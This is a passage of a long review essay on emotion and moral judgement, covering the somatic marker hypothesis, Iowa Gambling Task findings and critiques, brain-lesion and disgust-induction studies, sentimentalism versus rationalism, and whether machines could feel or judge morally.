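Without markers, the options look much alike, and a person has to compare them by logic alone. Damasio once offered a patient with vmPFC damage two dates for his next appointment. The man spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the man simply agreed. But the same man had driven calmly across a patch of ice on which another driver had just panicked, braked and skidded off the road. Damasio claims that emotion usually helps reasoning, not that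 it always does or that it can replace reasoning.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

For years laboratory tests could not detect the patients' problem, though it was obvious at home. In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa published a card game that could detect it. A player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks, and turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance.

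| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks and gradually came to prefer C and D. The six patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing mostly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Elliot played the game several times and never learned.

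The patients also did badly in a version where the good decks had large immediate penalties and even larger later rewards, so greed for large wins alone doesn't explain their choices. Bechara and Damasio described them as having "myopia for the future".

*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) reports skin conductance responses, a measure of sweating, for 7 patients and 12 healthy people during the game. Both groups reacted after winning or losing money. But the healthy players also began to react in the few seconds before choosing a card, and reacted more strongly when they were about to choose from a bad deck. The patients did not develop these anticipatory responses. Damasio thought the healthy players' anticipatory responses looked like the effect of somatic markers.

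In 1997 the Iowa group repeated the game with ten healthy players and six patients, stopping them every so often to ask what they thought was going on. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th. Before they had even a hunch, they seemed to sweat more when considering the bad decks and to choose them less often. About 30% of the healthy players never worked the game out but played well anyway. Half of the patients worked it out and still played badly. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide people before conscious knowledge does.

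### What the players knew

The researchers had asked the players only what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when answering such broad questions, especially things they aren't yet sure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore asked 20 players to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stick to one. They asked these questions after the first 20 cards and then after every ten more. Another 20 people answered the original questions and played about equally well, so the detailed questions don't seem to have taught anyone the game.

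Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of playing well, judging players by what each had seen so far. The $100 decks are better at first, since the penalty in deck B comes only after nine wins in a row, so a player who prefers them at that stage is using the evidence sensibly. By this standard, most players could identify a good deck from the first round of questions, and their answers were more reliable than their play. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain why.

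Maia and McClelland acknowledge that this doesn't show the players chose well because of what they knew. But it removes the reason to think that something unconscious must have guided them. The players' bodily responses might even have resulted from their knowledge, since someone who knows that deck B can cost $1,250 has good reason to sweat before choosing from it.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory is about whether an emotional signal is present, not whether the player is conscious of the facts. They added that the theory rests mainly on evidence from the patients, and that Damasio came up with it before anyone invented the game. They also asked why, if knowing which decks are bad causes the sweating, the patients who knew this didn't sweat.

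Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the injury might cut the connections from knowledge to both action and bodily responses. In that case the patients would neither sweat nor choose well, even if sweating normally contributes nothing to the choice. Maia and McClelland (2005) also reported that by the 50th card at least 80% of their players knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. The Iowa group had found no statistically significant difference in sweating between the decks before that point. Dunn and colleagues see the Iowa group's reply as a retreat, because the group was still stressing unconscious signals in 1999. It is a retreat from that claim, though Damasio had allowed from the start that markers could be conscious.

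### Why the patients lose

The patients' poor play may also have a simpler explanation. To win, a player has to abandon two decks that looked best at the start, and people with vmPFC damage often have trouble changing a habit once it stops being rewarded. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer began well. The patients then played about as well as healthy people. If they had lacked the markers to tell good decks from bad, they should have kept losing.

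Maia and McClelland also point out that "myopia for the future" doesn't fit the rules of the game, because each penalty comes as soon as its card is drawn. Someone who cared only about the next card would still do better to choose from C or D, since ten cards from either deck gain $250 overall, while ten from A or B lose $250.

Bechara and colleagues answered that giving up a habit requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland responded that the vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain that helps to select actions, and that damage to the connected part of the striatum causes the same difficulty with changing habits. A signal could therefore go straight from the vmPFC to the striatum without involving the body.

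The simpler explanation doesn't account for everything, because trouble with changing habits doesn't always make someone play the ordinary game badly. Some people with schizophrenia play it well but do badly when the experimenters keep changing which decks are good. But the Fellows and Farah experiment is still a serious problem for Damasio, because the patients learned which decks to avoid in a game much like the one where they had seemed unable to.

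### What the sweating means

In the standard game, the bad decks also have the largest wins and losses. Players might therefore sweat because the stakes are high rather than because the deck is bad. Tomb and colleagues tested this in 2002 by giving the good decks the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now sweated more before choosing from them.

Damasio's group replied that a marker can be positive, so the players may have been responding to a good prospect. That is consistent with the theory, but if sweating can mean either "choose this" or "avoid this", a player needs another signal to tell which it means. Maia and McClelland note that the group had not found one. Dunn and colleagues recommend also measuring the heart and facial muscles, because skin conductance is poor at distinguishing pleasant from unpleasant reactions.

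The timing is uncertain too. In a similar task with monkeys, the response came after the animal had decided, while it was waiting for its reward. Human players may likewise have already decided when their skin responds. In a study of 96 students, only the best third sweated more before bad choices, though the middle third also learned the game.

### Playing without signals from the body

A more direct test is whether people play badly when their brains receive less information from their bodies. Dunn and colleagues describe several such studies. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nerves from producing responses such as sweating and a racing heart, played better than healthy people. Patients whose spinal cords had been severed at the neck played normally. In a third study, which the researchers had published only as a conference abstract, 20 people with damage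 to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord played slightly worse than normal.

Defenders can say that these patients still had other sources of bodily information, such as hormones and the muscles of the face. They can also say that the patients used the as-if loop. This second reply is less convincing for autonomic failure, because brain scans of people with the disease show reduced grey matter in some of the regions that the loop is supposed to depend on.

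The as-if loop makes Damasio's theory very hard to test. The theory can explain good choices by the body loop when signals from the body reach the brain, and by the as-if loop when they don't. Dunn and colleagues doubt that anyone could block every route from the body and the as-if loop as well. They still call the theory elegant, and think there is reasonable evidence for Damasio's account of the brain regions involved. But evidence that these regions take part in decisions doesn't establish that they do so by representing the body, which is the claim that sets his theory apart.

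### Later tests

Maia and McClelland had not measured skin conductance, so their players might have had bodily responses before they had any knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, repeated the experiment with 32 people, using real money and measuring skin conductance. Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before that, their anticipatory responses did not differ between good and bad decks. However, players who later showed knowledge did react more strongly to penalties from the bad decks before they had it. Perhaps being upset by a loss helps people to learn from it. If so, emotion plays a part in learning, though not through the anticipatory markers that Damasio proposed.

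Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined the results of earlier studies of healthy people. Across 15 studies, people with stronger anticipatory responses tended to play better, but the correlation (*r* = .22) accounts for only about 5% of the differences in play. Across eight studies, responses also differed between good and bad decks, but this effect was smaller (*r* = .10) and accounts for about 1% of the differences in responses. Simonovic and colleagues count both results as support for Damasio, but warn that journals have probably published positive results more readily than negative ones. Even if the correlations are real, knowledge of the game may explain them by both improving people's play and making them sweat.

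Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, used a simpler game in which players won or lost ten points each time they chose one of two "money machines". With one machine, they won half the time. With the other, they won 70% of the time for 40 rounds and then, without warning, only 30%. A second study had 200 rounds and two such changes. The 36 people in each study learned to choose the better machine and adjusted when the odds changed, though not completely. Their anticipatory skin conductance did not reliably predict good choices in either study.

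Small experiments like these often miss small effects. Wright and Rakow put the typical number of participants in such research at about 40, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of .22 nearly three times out of four. A few negative results therefore can't show that anticipatory responses have no effect, but they do make it unlikely that such responses are the main thing keeping people away from bad decks.

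The game may not be a very good model of life, since healthy players often choose badly in it, yet most of them presumably keep their jobs and marriages. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites a review in which 13 of 17 studies found healthy players choosing the losing deck B as often as the winning deck D. Both decks bring a penalty only once in ten cards, and people seem to notice how often they lose more than how much.

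### Choosing a deck and judging an act

The idea that emotion matters in practical decisions has held up much better than the idea that it works through bodily markers. Verweij, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, describe near agreement among brain researchers that emotions at least limit and bias our social decisions. Elliot's case and others like it are still good evidence that a person can reason well in a test and manage his life terribly. But one can accept all this and still think that the brain evaluates options without using signals from the body or simulating them.

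Neither idea is yet about moral judgement. The Iowa Gambling Task contains no moral question. Choosing from deck A is imprudent, but nobody in the game makes a promise, gets hurt or deserves blame. Damasio argued that Descartes was wrong to separate moral judgement from the body, but the game can't support that claim.

The patients' results give some reason to distinguish choosing from judging. Those who worked out the game correctly identified the bad decks but still chose from them, although these were judgements about money, not morality. On Damasio's theory, people without markers can still reach decisions by logic, but slowly and often badly. This gives emotion a causal role in deciding well, which is a much weaker claim than that emotion is part of what moral judgement is. Researchers had to give such patients moral dilemmas to find out whether they judge right and wrong differently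 from other people.

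## What brain damage and induced emotion show about moral judgement

If the man had just forgotten about lunch, his friend would probably think he had done wrong, and she would be angry. *Emotion and moral judgment* (Avramova and Inbar, 2013) distinguishes three claims about how emotion relates to moral judgement. Emotion may follow from the judgement, so that she is angry because she thinks he wronged her. It may amplify the judgement, so that she would have blamed him anyway but blames him more because she is angry. Or it may moralise the act, so that without the anger she would have seen the forgotten lunch as a nuisance rather than a wrong.

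Each claim is stronger than the one before, and only the claims that emotion amplifies or moralises give it a causal role in judgement. Even the claim that emotion moralises does not make emotion a constitutive part of moral judgement, because if anger can lead people to judge a nuisance morally wrong, something else might do the same.

Plenty of evidence shows that emotion accompanies moral judgement. People who read about consensual incest between siblings report nausea and a loss of appetite. The muscle that raises the upper lip in disgust becomes active both when people drink something foul and when someone treats them unfairly in a game. But these studies can't show whether the feeling contributed to the verdict or resulted from it. To find out, researchers have studied people who have lost some of their emotions, and have tried to induce emotions in people who haven't.

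### Six patients and fifty scenarios

The best-known study of lost emotion is *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), by Koenigs, Young, Damasio and colleagues. They compared six people with damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain with twelve people who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. The six patients were of normal intelligence, but none had normal skin responses to disturbing pictures. Interviews and reports from their families indicated that five of the six had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and that the sixth had a milder reduction.

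Everyone answered questions about 50 imaginary scenarios, each ending in a question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?"

| Kind of scenario | Number | Example | How the vmPFC patients answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | Turning a harvester to collect more turnips | Much like the others |
| Impersonal | 11 | Keeping the cash from a lost wallet | Much like the others |
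| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Leaving an injured hiker by the road to protect your car's leather seats | All refused every time |
| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Smothering your baby to save a number of people | Approved more often |

In the high-conflict scenarios, the patients' odds of approving the harm were 4.70 times those of the healthy people and 5.38 times those of the people with other brain damage. The odds are the number of approvals for each refusal. If healthy people approved half the time, an odds ratio of 4.70 would mean that the patients approved about 82% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only six patients, and the difference from the healthy group was only just statistically significant. But the patients approved more often than either comparison group in all 13 scenarios. *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial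 prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) reported a similar result in Italy with seven other patients, who also answered the personal dilemmas faster than healthy people did.

The patients gave ordinary answers to 37 of the 50 scenarios, and these matter at least as much as their unusual ones. None of the patients would have left the hiker by the road. Healthy raters found the personal scenarios much more upsetting than the impersonal ones, but they found the low-conflict and high-conflict ones about equally upsetting. If people could reject an upsetting act only by being upset, the patients should have given unusual answers to both the low-conflict and the high-conflict scenarios.

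Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the moral rules they had learned before their injuries, including rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. Knowing the rules is enough to judge a case where only the rule against harm applies. When the two rules conflict, most people's reluctance to smother a baby helps them decide, and someone without that reluctance is more likely to favour saving the most people.

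This account is plausible, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's summary, which describes "a necessary role for emotion" in generating such judgements. Emotion may be necessary for people to give the usual answers in a certain kind of hard case. But the patients also gave answers in those cases, and many healthy people agreed with them.

### What the patients had lost

Koenigs and colleagues did not measure what anyone felt while answering. Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010), in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, recorded skin conductance during the dilemmas. Healthy people sweated before approving of a personal harm, and those who sweated more approved of fewer such harms. The vmPFC patients approved of more of these harms and did not sweat beforehand.

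The two findings fit the theory that a bad feeling normally holds people back. But as with Elliot, the injury might have caused the missing response and the unusual answers independently. Avramova and Inbar point out that the vmPFC also helps people see someone else's point of view and combine different kinds of value. Perhaps the patients didn't realise that others would find their answers shocking. Healthy people may have sweated because they worried about what the experimenters would think of them, rather than because they were imagining a death.

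It is also unclear how much feeling such patients have lost. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe conflicting findings. In one study, patients reported a sharp drop in negative emotions. In a later one, they responded normally to attempts to change their mood and were generally more prone to negative feelings than other people. One study found that they felt little regret after losing a gamble, while another found normal regret. The discrepancy may depend on whether the damage extended to a neighbouring region further to the side.

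The location of the damage also seems to matter for how patients treat others. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 patients could exert effort to earn rewards for themselves or for another person. As a group, they worked less hard for the other person than the comparison groups did. But patients with damage towards the side of the region were more helpful than people with brain damage elsewhere, and only damage near the midline made people less helpful. A study of six patients can't separate such effects. It is also unclear whether patients who lack empathy are unable to empathise or just less inclined to, as Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*

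Results from the ultimatum game are even harder to reconcile with the idea that patients with vmPFC damage are unemotional calculators. In the game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, in which case neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008) reports that most people refuse offers of less than about a third of the total. Patients with vmPFC damage refuse more low offers than healthy people do, but they should refuse fewer if people refuse out of indignation and the damage removes emotion.

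Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens emotions that involve concern for other people, such as compassion and guilt, but also makes patients short-tempered when provoked. The dilemmas are about imaginary strangers, whereas a mean offer is a real insult. This fits what families report about the patients. But a theory that can explain unusual answers by too little emotion in one task and too much in another needs an independent way of telling which to expect. Either way, these patients are not examples of people who judge without any emotion.

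### The failed poisoner

People answer questions like "Would you smother the baby?" differently from questions like "Would it be wrong to smother the baby?" The 2007 result might therefore reflect the patients' choices, or their predictions of what they would choose, more than their moral judgements.

A later study avoids this problem. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) asked nine vmPFC patients to rate other people's actions on a scale from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally permissible). Whether someone meant to cause harm and whether harm resulted varied independently across the stories. In one, a woman puts what she thinks is poison in her friend's coffee, but it is only sugar.

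The patients agreed with the comparison groups about harmless acts, accidents and successful attempts to do harm, but were more lenient about failed attempts. All nine rated a failed attempt to harm someone as more permissible than harming someone by accident, while the other participants tended to do the opposite.

The patients had taken some notice of the intention, since they rated failed attempts as worse than innocent acts, and deliberate harm as worse than accidental harm. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, other patients with this damage were about as good as anyone else at detecting what people intended, although earlier studies disagree on this. Young and colleagues therefore suggest that the patients know the woman meant to kill her friend but don't have the usual horrified reaction to it. The friend only drinks sweet coffee, so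 there is no death to react to either, and the patients judge the act by its harmless outcome.

That is an inference, because Young and colleagues did not measure emotion during the task. If it is right, emotion affects how much weight a known fact receives in moral judgement itself, not only in decisions. Even so, the patients judged three of the four kinds of act like everybody else.

### Damage in childhood

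All these patients had grown up with working brains. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues gave similar scenarios to people who had suffered vmPFC damage as children or teenagers, as the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes. The people injured young also approved of sacrifices for the greater good more often than others did, but unlike people injured as adults, they approved of plainly selfish acts too. One said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss. The earlier the injury, the more selfish acts they approved of, and those injured before age five approved of the most.

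But they gave the same answers as everyone else when someone could save others from harm by telling a lie. Taber-Thomas and colleagues concluded that the patients appreciated others' welfare but gave it too little weight against their own interests.

They think the vmPFC helps children learn from unpleasant experience that selfish acts are bad, much as children learn not to push people in Cushman's theory. Once a child has learned the lesson, she can keep it without that part of the brain. This would explain why Elliot and others like him could still say what was right.

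So emotion may be more important for learning moral judgement than for exercising it. If so, adults who lack emotion but have already learned to judge are a poor test of whether emotion is necessary for moral judgement. But the evidence about learning doesn't isolate emotion either, because someone whose brain is bad at learning from punishment may have trouble learning moral judgement for reasons that have little to do with what he feels.

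### The opposite pattern

In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the same 50 scenarios to five men with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In one of the high-conflict scenarios, you are the captain of a damaged submarine without enough oxygen for everyone. You can save the crew only by shooting an injured man who is going to die of his wounds anyway. The five patients approved of such harms less often than eleven healthy men did, whereas patients with vmPFC damage approve of them more often than healthy people do. The hippocampal patients also had stronger skin responses than normal and said they had gone by emotional instinct.

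Damage to the hippocampus makes it hard to picture a scene. McCormick and colleagues think that healthy people feel bad about shooting the man, but then imagine what will happen to the rest of the crew and reconsider. Someone who can't picture the crew's future vividly is left with the bad feeling.

Poor imagination can't be the whole explanation, because vmPFC patients often have trouble imagining scenes too, according to a review of both kinds of damage by McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*. The difference seems to be the bad feeling, which is strong in the hippocampal patients and missing in the vmPFC patients. The hippocampal patients are therefore some of the better evidence that feeling influences the answers, even though there were only five of them. They also show that an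 injury can change people's moral answers without reducing their emotions, so a change in the answers isn't enough to show that emotion is missing.

### Psychopathy and alexithymia

Philosophers have long been interested in psychopaths, who feel little guilt or compassion and often treat others very badly. If psychopaths also fail to understand right and wrong, their lack of feeling may explain why.

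The usual test of this understanding asks people to tell moral rules from conventions. Most children say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be all right with the teacher's permission. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that imprisoned psychopaths did not draw this distinction. He had proposed that people have a mechanism that inhibits violence by making signs of distress in others unpleasant. On his account, children come to associate hitting, but not talking in class, with a victim's tears. People without the mechanism would not form that association, so moral rules and conventions would seem alike to them.

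But Blair's psychopaths mistakenly treated conventions like moral rules, saying that talking in class, for example, would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it. Perhaps they wanted to look reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told 109 prisoners how many of the acts on a list were moral violations, so that condemning everything would not help them look good. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores then did not predict how well they identified the violations, although some components of the scores were slightly predictive.

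Psychopaths tend to approve of harmful sacrifices in personal dilemmas more often than other people. That might be because they care about the greater number, but they might equally just mind less about hurting someone. May's *Moral Rationalism on the Brain* describes a burglar who found an irate old man at home, beat him unconscious because he wouldn't be quiet, and then napped on the sofa until the police woke him, which was stupid as well as callous. Psychopaths often have a poor attention span, an inflated idea of themselves and difficulty learning from punishment, so whatever they misunderstand about morality could be due to faulty reasoning as well as missing emotion.

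People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. They may know that they are upset but not whether they are angry or afraid. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (Patil and Silani, 2014) reports an online study in which 331 Italian speakers answered questionnaires and judged two cases, the footbridge case and one in which someone flips a switch to divert toxic fumes from five patients to one. People with more alexithymia thought it more appropriate to push the man off the footbridge. In the statistical analysis, this appeared to be because they had less warmth and concern for others, not because they were worse at seeing another person's point of view.

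This study compared people at a single time, so it can't establish what caused what, and it used only one dilemma of each kind. As in the studies of patients, people with less concern for others were more willing to harm one person to save several. Neither this study nor those of patients found anyone who had stopped making moral judgements.

### Disgust by hypnosis, smell and taste

Inducing an emotion should be a cleaner test of its role in moral judgement than studying people who lack it, because researchers can choose at random who feels it. If the emotion is unrelated to the act being judged, any effect on the verdict can't be due to what people believe about the act.

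In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. People judged theft, bribery and other offences more harshly if the description contained their word. One story contained no offence and was about a student representative who picked discussion topics that would interest everybody. Some of those who felt disgusted still thought there was something wrong with him.

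This is the main experimental evidence that emotion can moralise, but the ratings make it less impressive. Even the disgusted group gave the student an average of only about 14 on a scale where 100 meant extremely wrong, so most of them evidently could tell that he had done little or nothing wrong. One story is also weak support for the claim that disgust can make any innocent act seem wrong.

The claim that disgust amplifies moral judgements seemed to have much more support. Simone Schnall and colleagues found in 2008 that people judged moral offences more severely if they were near a bad smell, sat in a dirty room or had just watched a disgusting film. The effect was strongest in people who paid close attention to their bodily sensations. In another experiment, a bitter drink made people judge more harshly than a sweet one did, but only if they were politically conservative.

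These results have not held up well. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies, published and unpublished, in which researchers had induced disgust unrelated to the act being judged. The average effect was *d* = 0.11, which means that a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen other person about 53% of the time. Landy and Goodwin also found signs that studies with no effect were less likely to have been published. When they corrected for this, the average effect was −0.01, effectively zero.

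In 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported repeating the bitter drink experiment with 1,137 people in eleven samples, compared with 57 in the original. They found no reliable effect on moral judgements, either overall or among conservatives, although smells and tastes had previously seemed to work better than other methods.

Anger from an unrelated source may affect moral judgement slightly more than disgust from an unrelated source, though fewer people have tested it. Avramova and Inbar describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a man beating up a teenager, then judged unrelated cases of carelessness. Among those who believed the attacker had gone unpunished, angrier people recommended harsher punishments for the careless. Those who believed he had been punished were no harsher than usual, however angry they felt. So even in this experiment, the effect of anger depended on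 whether people thought justice had been done.

The failure of the disgust experiments leaves open whether emotions about the act itself affect the verdict. The friend is angry about the forgotten lunch itself, whereas a bad smell in the restaurant has nothing to do with it, and people may be good at ignoring the smell. But relevant emotions are much harder to study, because almost anything that changes how people feel about an act also changes what they believe about it or notice in it. Patil and Silani cite a study in which people were less willing to sacrifice someone after seeing a photograph of the victim. The photograph may have made them feel more, but it may also have reminded them that the victim was a person, which is a reason not to kill him.

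One experiment that Patil and Silani mention partly avoids this difficulty, because it changed people's brain chemistry without giving them any new information about the victim. Crockett and colleagues gave people a drug that increases the effect of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. People who took it became less willing to approve of harmful sacrifices, and the effect was greater in those with more empathy. The drug might have altered something other than emotion, but the result is what one would expect if dislike of harming people influences the answers.

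### Which comes first

Some evidence suggests that people don't reach moral verdicts by consulting their feelings. If they did, they should know how they feel before they know what they think. In 2017 Corey Cusimano and colleagues timed people as they reported their judgements or their emotions. Across four studies, people were faster to say that an event was bad than to say what emotion they felt about it, and they were no slower to say whether someone was to blame than to name their emotion. Studies of electrical activity in the brain support this too. May describes two in which people seem to have judged an act immoral a fraction of a second before they judged it disgusting.

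Both findings count against the idea that people notice an emotion and infer from it that something is wrong. They are less of a problem for Haidt, because a flash of feeling might produce a verdict before the person can name it. To say they are angry, people have to look inward and choose a word, which takes time even if they were angry from the start. But a feeling that nobody has yet noticed is hard to tell apart from a quick unconscious evaluation, which makes Haidt's claim harder to test.

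Full-blown moral emotions often seem to come after the judgement. May notes that people who become vegetarians for moral reasons are more likely to find meat disgusting than those who do it for their health, presumably because they first decided that eating it was wrong. Similarly, if the friend gets a message explaining the accident, she changes her mind about the man and her anger fades.

### Feeling or inference

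The claim that emotion follows from moral judgement is secure. The claim that emotion amplifies moral judgement is doubtful for disgust unrelated to the act being judged. It is fairly well supported for feelings about the act itself, provided "amplifies" includes deciding the judgement when considerations conflict, though most of that evidence comes from very small groups of patients. Hardly any evidence supports the third claim, that emotion can turn an innocent act into a moral matter.

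Sentimentalists such as Jesse Prinz hold that moral judgements depend essentially on emotions, and are not just influenced by them. For Prinz, to believe that an act is wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it. On his view, the emotion conveys the thought "wrong" as a mental image of red might convey the thought that cherries are red.

One objection to Prinz is that people can judge tax evasion to be wrong without feeling much about it. He can answer that a sentiment is a disposition, so it is enough that they would feel angry or ashamed on suitable occasions. The vmPFC patients are therefore a better test, because their dispositions to feel have been damaged, and they still condemn leaving the hiker by the road. Sentimentalists can reply, correctly, that the damage was only partial. They can also say that the patients' verdicts are left over from when they had normal feelings,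 as someone who has gone blind still knows that bananas are yellow. The selfish answers of people injured in early childhood fit this second reply quite well.

But the comparison with colour doesn't show what Prinz needs it to show. Someone blind from birth can judge that ripe bananas are yellow from what other people say. She has never seen yellow, and her judgement ultimately depends on people who have, but it is still a judgement, and it is true. A person who learned about right and wrong from others' reactions might be in the same position.

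May defends rationalism, the view that moral judgement is fundamentally a matter of inference, which may be quick and unconscious. He accepts that the patients' missing feelings impair their decisions, but argues that slight positive or negative feelings help with all kinds of thinking, not especially moral thinking. Patients with damage like Elliot's also struggle to decide which apples to buy. People with Capgras syndrome recognise their spouse's face but no longer get the feeling of familiarity, and conclude that an impostor has taken their spouse's place. If feelings contribute to recognising a face, their contribution to moral judgement doesn't make morality a special product of emotion. Like Malle, May also thinks that an aversion becomes a moral verdict only with the help of something like a rule.

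May's argument works against the traditional view that moral judgements depend on emotion in a way that judgements about geography do not. It works less well as a defence of reason against feeling, because if the two are as entangled in the brain as he says, a sentimentalist could cite the same evidence. May allows that updated versions of sentimentalism might fit the evidence. He also concedes that neuroscience can't settle whether the unconscious processes he describes are inference or mere computation.

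The evidence from these patients somewhat favours the rationalist answer to the constitutive question but doesn't settle it. The patients make recognisable moral judgements with much less feeling than other people have (and, the philosopher Adina Roskies argues, without being moved to act on them). Nobody has yet tested the moral judgement of someone who has never had any emotions. A machine might be the first such case. May says rationalists would expect an android to acquire moral judgement if it lived among other social creatures and could learn, work out what others were thinking, calculate outcomes and classify acts under rules. But he doubts that reasoning alone would be enough, and thinks an android with no goals or desires would probably be incapable of full moral judgement.

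## Whether emotion is itself information processing

Even if May is right that moral judgement requires emotion as well as reasoning, a computer might be able to make moral judgements, because emotion might itself be a kind of information processing.

### Feelings as signals of value

Damasio's theory makes it easy to reply that emotion is itself information processing. On his account, a man's bad feeling about a charming business partner is useful because it marks the partnership as bad before the man has worked out why. A computer could mark it as bad with a negative number, even if the computer felt nothing, just as the model-free program in Cushman's theory does with pushing people. So a computationalist can accept everything Damasio found about Elliot and say that Elliot's brain had lost one of its signals.

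The as-if loop strengthens the reply because it bypasses the stomach and guides the choice with a representation of a bodily state. Computers can represent things that aren't happening, as flight simulators do. If the loop can guide a choice without signals from the stomach, a computer could use one too.

Damasio could answer that the loop works only because it reproduces what a real body once did, so a brain that had never had a body would have nothing to reproduce. But that concerns only where the pattern came from. A chess program that learned by playing millions of games still works when copied onto a computer that has never played one.

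He could also answer that a signal has to be felt to work. Closer to Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* quotes his view that the conscious nature of feelings is "not a neutral trait", since consciousness lets an organism act deliberately instead of blindly. *'I feel, therefore I am'*, Eagleman's (2026) review of Damasio's latest book, describes a related argument that signals between body and brain couldn't draw attention to themselves or their cause if they didn't feel good or bad.

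Yet a laptop interrupts whatever it is doing when its battery runs low, presumably without feeling anything. Damasio's own theory also allows a somatic marker to bias a person's choice without the person noticing it. Feeling may be how evolution got animals to attend to their bodies, and other ways may be possible.

The signal reply won't satisfy people who think that a moral judge must actually feel something. For them, a negative number isn't enough, even if it guides a machine's choices as well as a feeling would.

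### A body with something to lose

One reason to think a number isn't enough is that nothing is at stake for the machine. Programmers design a chess program to win, but losing does it no harm. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals such a machine is pursuing. Living things have their own goal of survival, which they pursue through homeostasis, keeping conditions inside the body, such as temperature, within the range that life requires. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well this is going.

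Man and Damasio therefore propose machines that regulate their own condition. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains how this might work. Paper cuts don't threaten a metal robot, but a robot made of soft material with embedded sensors could detect a cut that threatened the parts inside and start a repair. Neural networks could connect the robot's internal condition with what it sees and hears, so that it learned for itself what to avoid. Man and Damasio expect such a robot to discover basic goals and values rather than get them from its designers, and to have "equivalents to feeling".

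Self-regulation alone can't be enough for feeling. A phone that shuts down when it gets too hot regulates itself, but hardly anyone thinks it feels the heat. Man and Damasio say that today's robots don't represent their internal states in a way that would let them experience those states, which leaves open how to build robots that do.

A concern for one's own survival is also not a moral concern. Man and Damasio suggest two rules for their robots, to feel good and to feel empathy, and argue that a compulsory link between a robot's feelings and other people's would make it behave ethically. The second rule contributes most to ethical behaviour. Psychopaths have living bodies and plenty to lose, and they often treat others very badly. If moral judgement requires something to be at stake, it is often at stake for someone other than the person judging. The friend in the restaurant loses nothing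 if the stranger at the roadside dies.

In later interviews, Damasio is more sceptical of existing AI than of machines in general. In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he said that even very complex AI systems are not alive, and that a computer is in no danger of dying as long as it has electricity. Someone could attack a robot with an axe, but a robot doesn't grow up, decline and die as we do. Asked whether a vulnerable body might make an AI conscious, he said it could, though not in the way we are. In an earlier interview, Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, he said that a computer that could regulate itself and sense deviations would be on the way to having feelings. So he objects to the idea of a mind that has nothing to protect, but a machine could in principle have something to protect.

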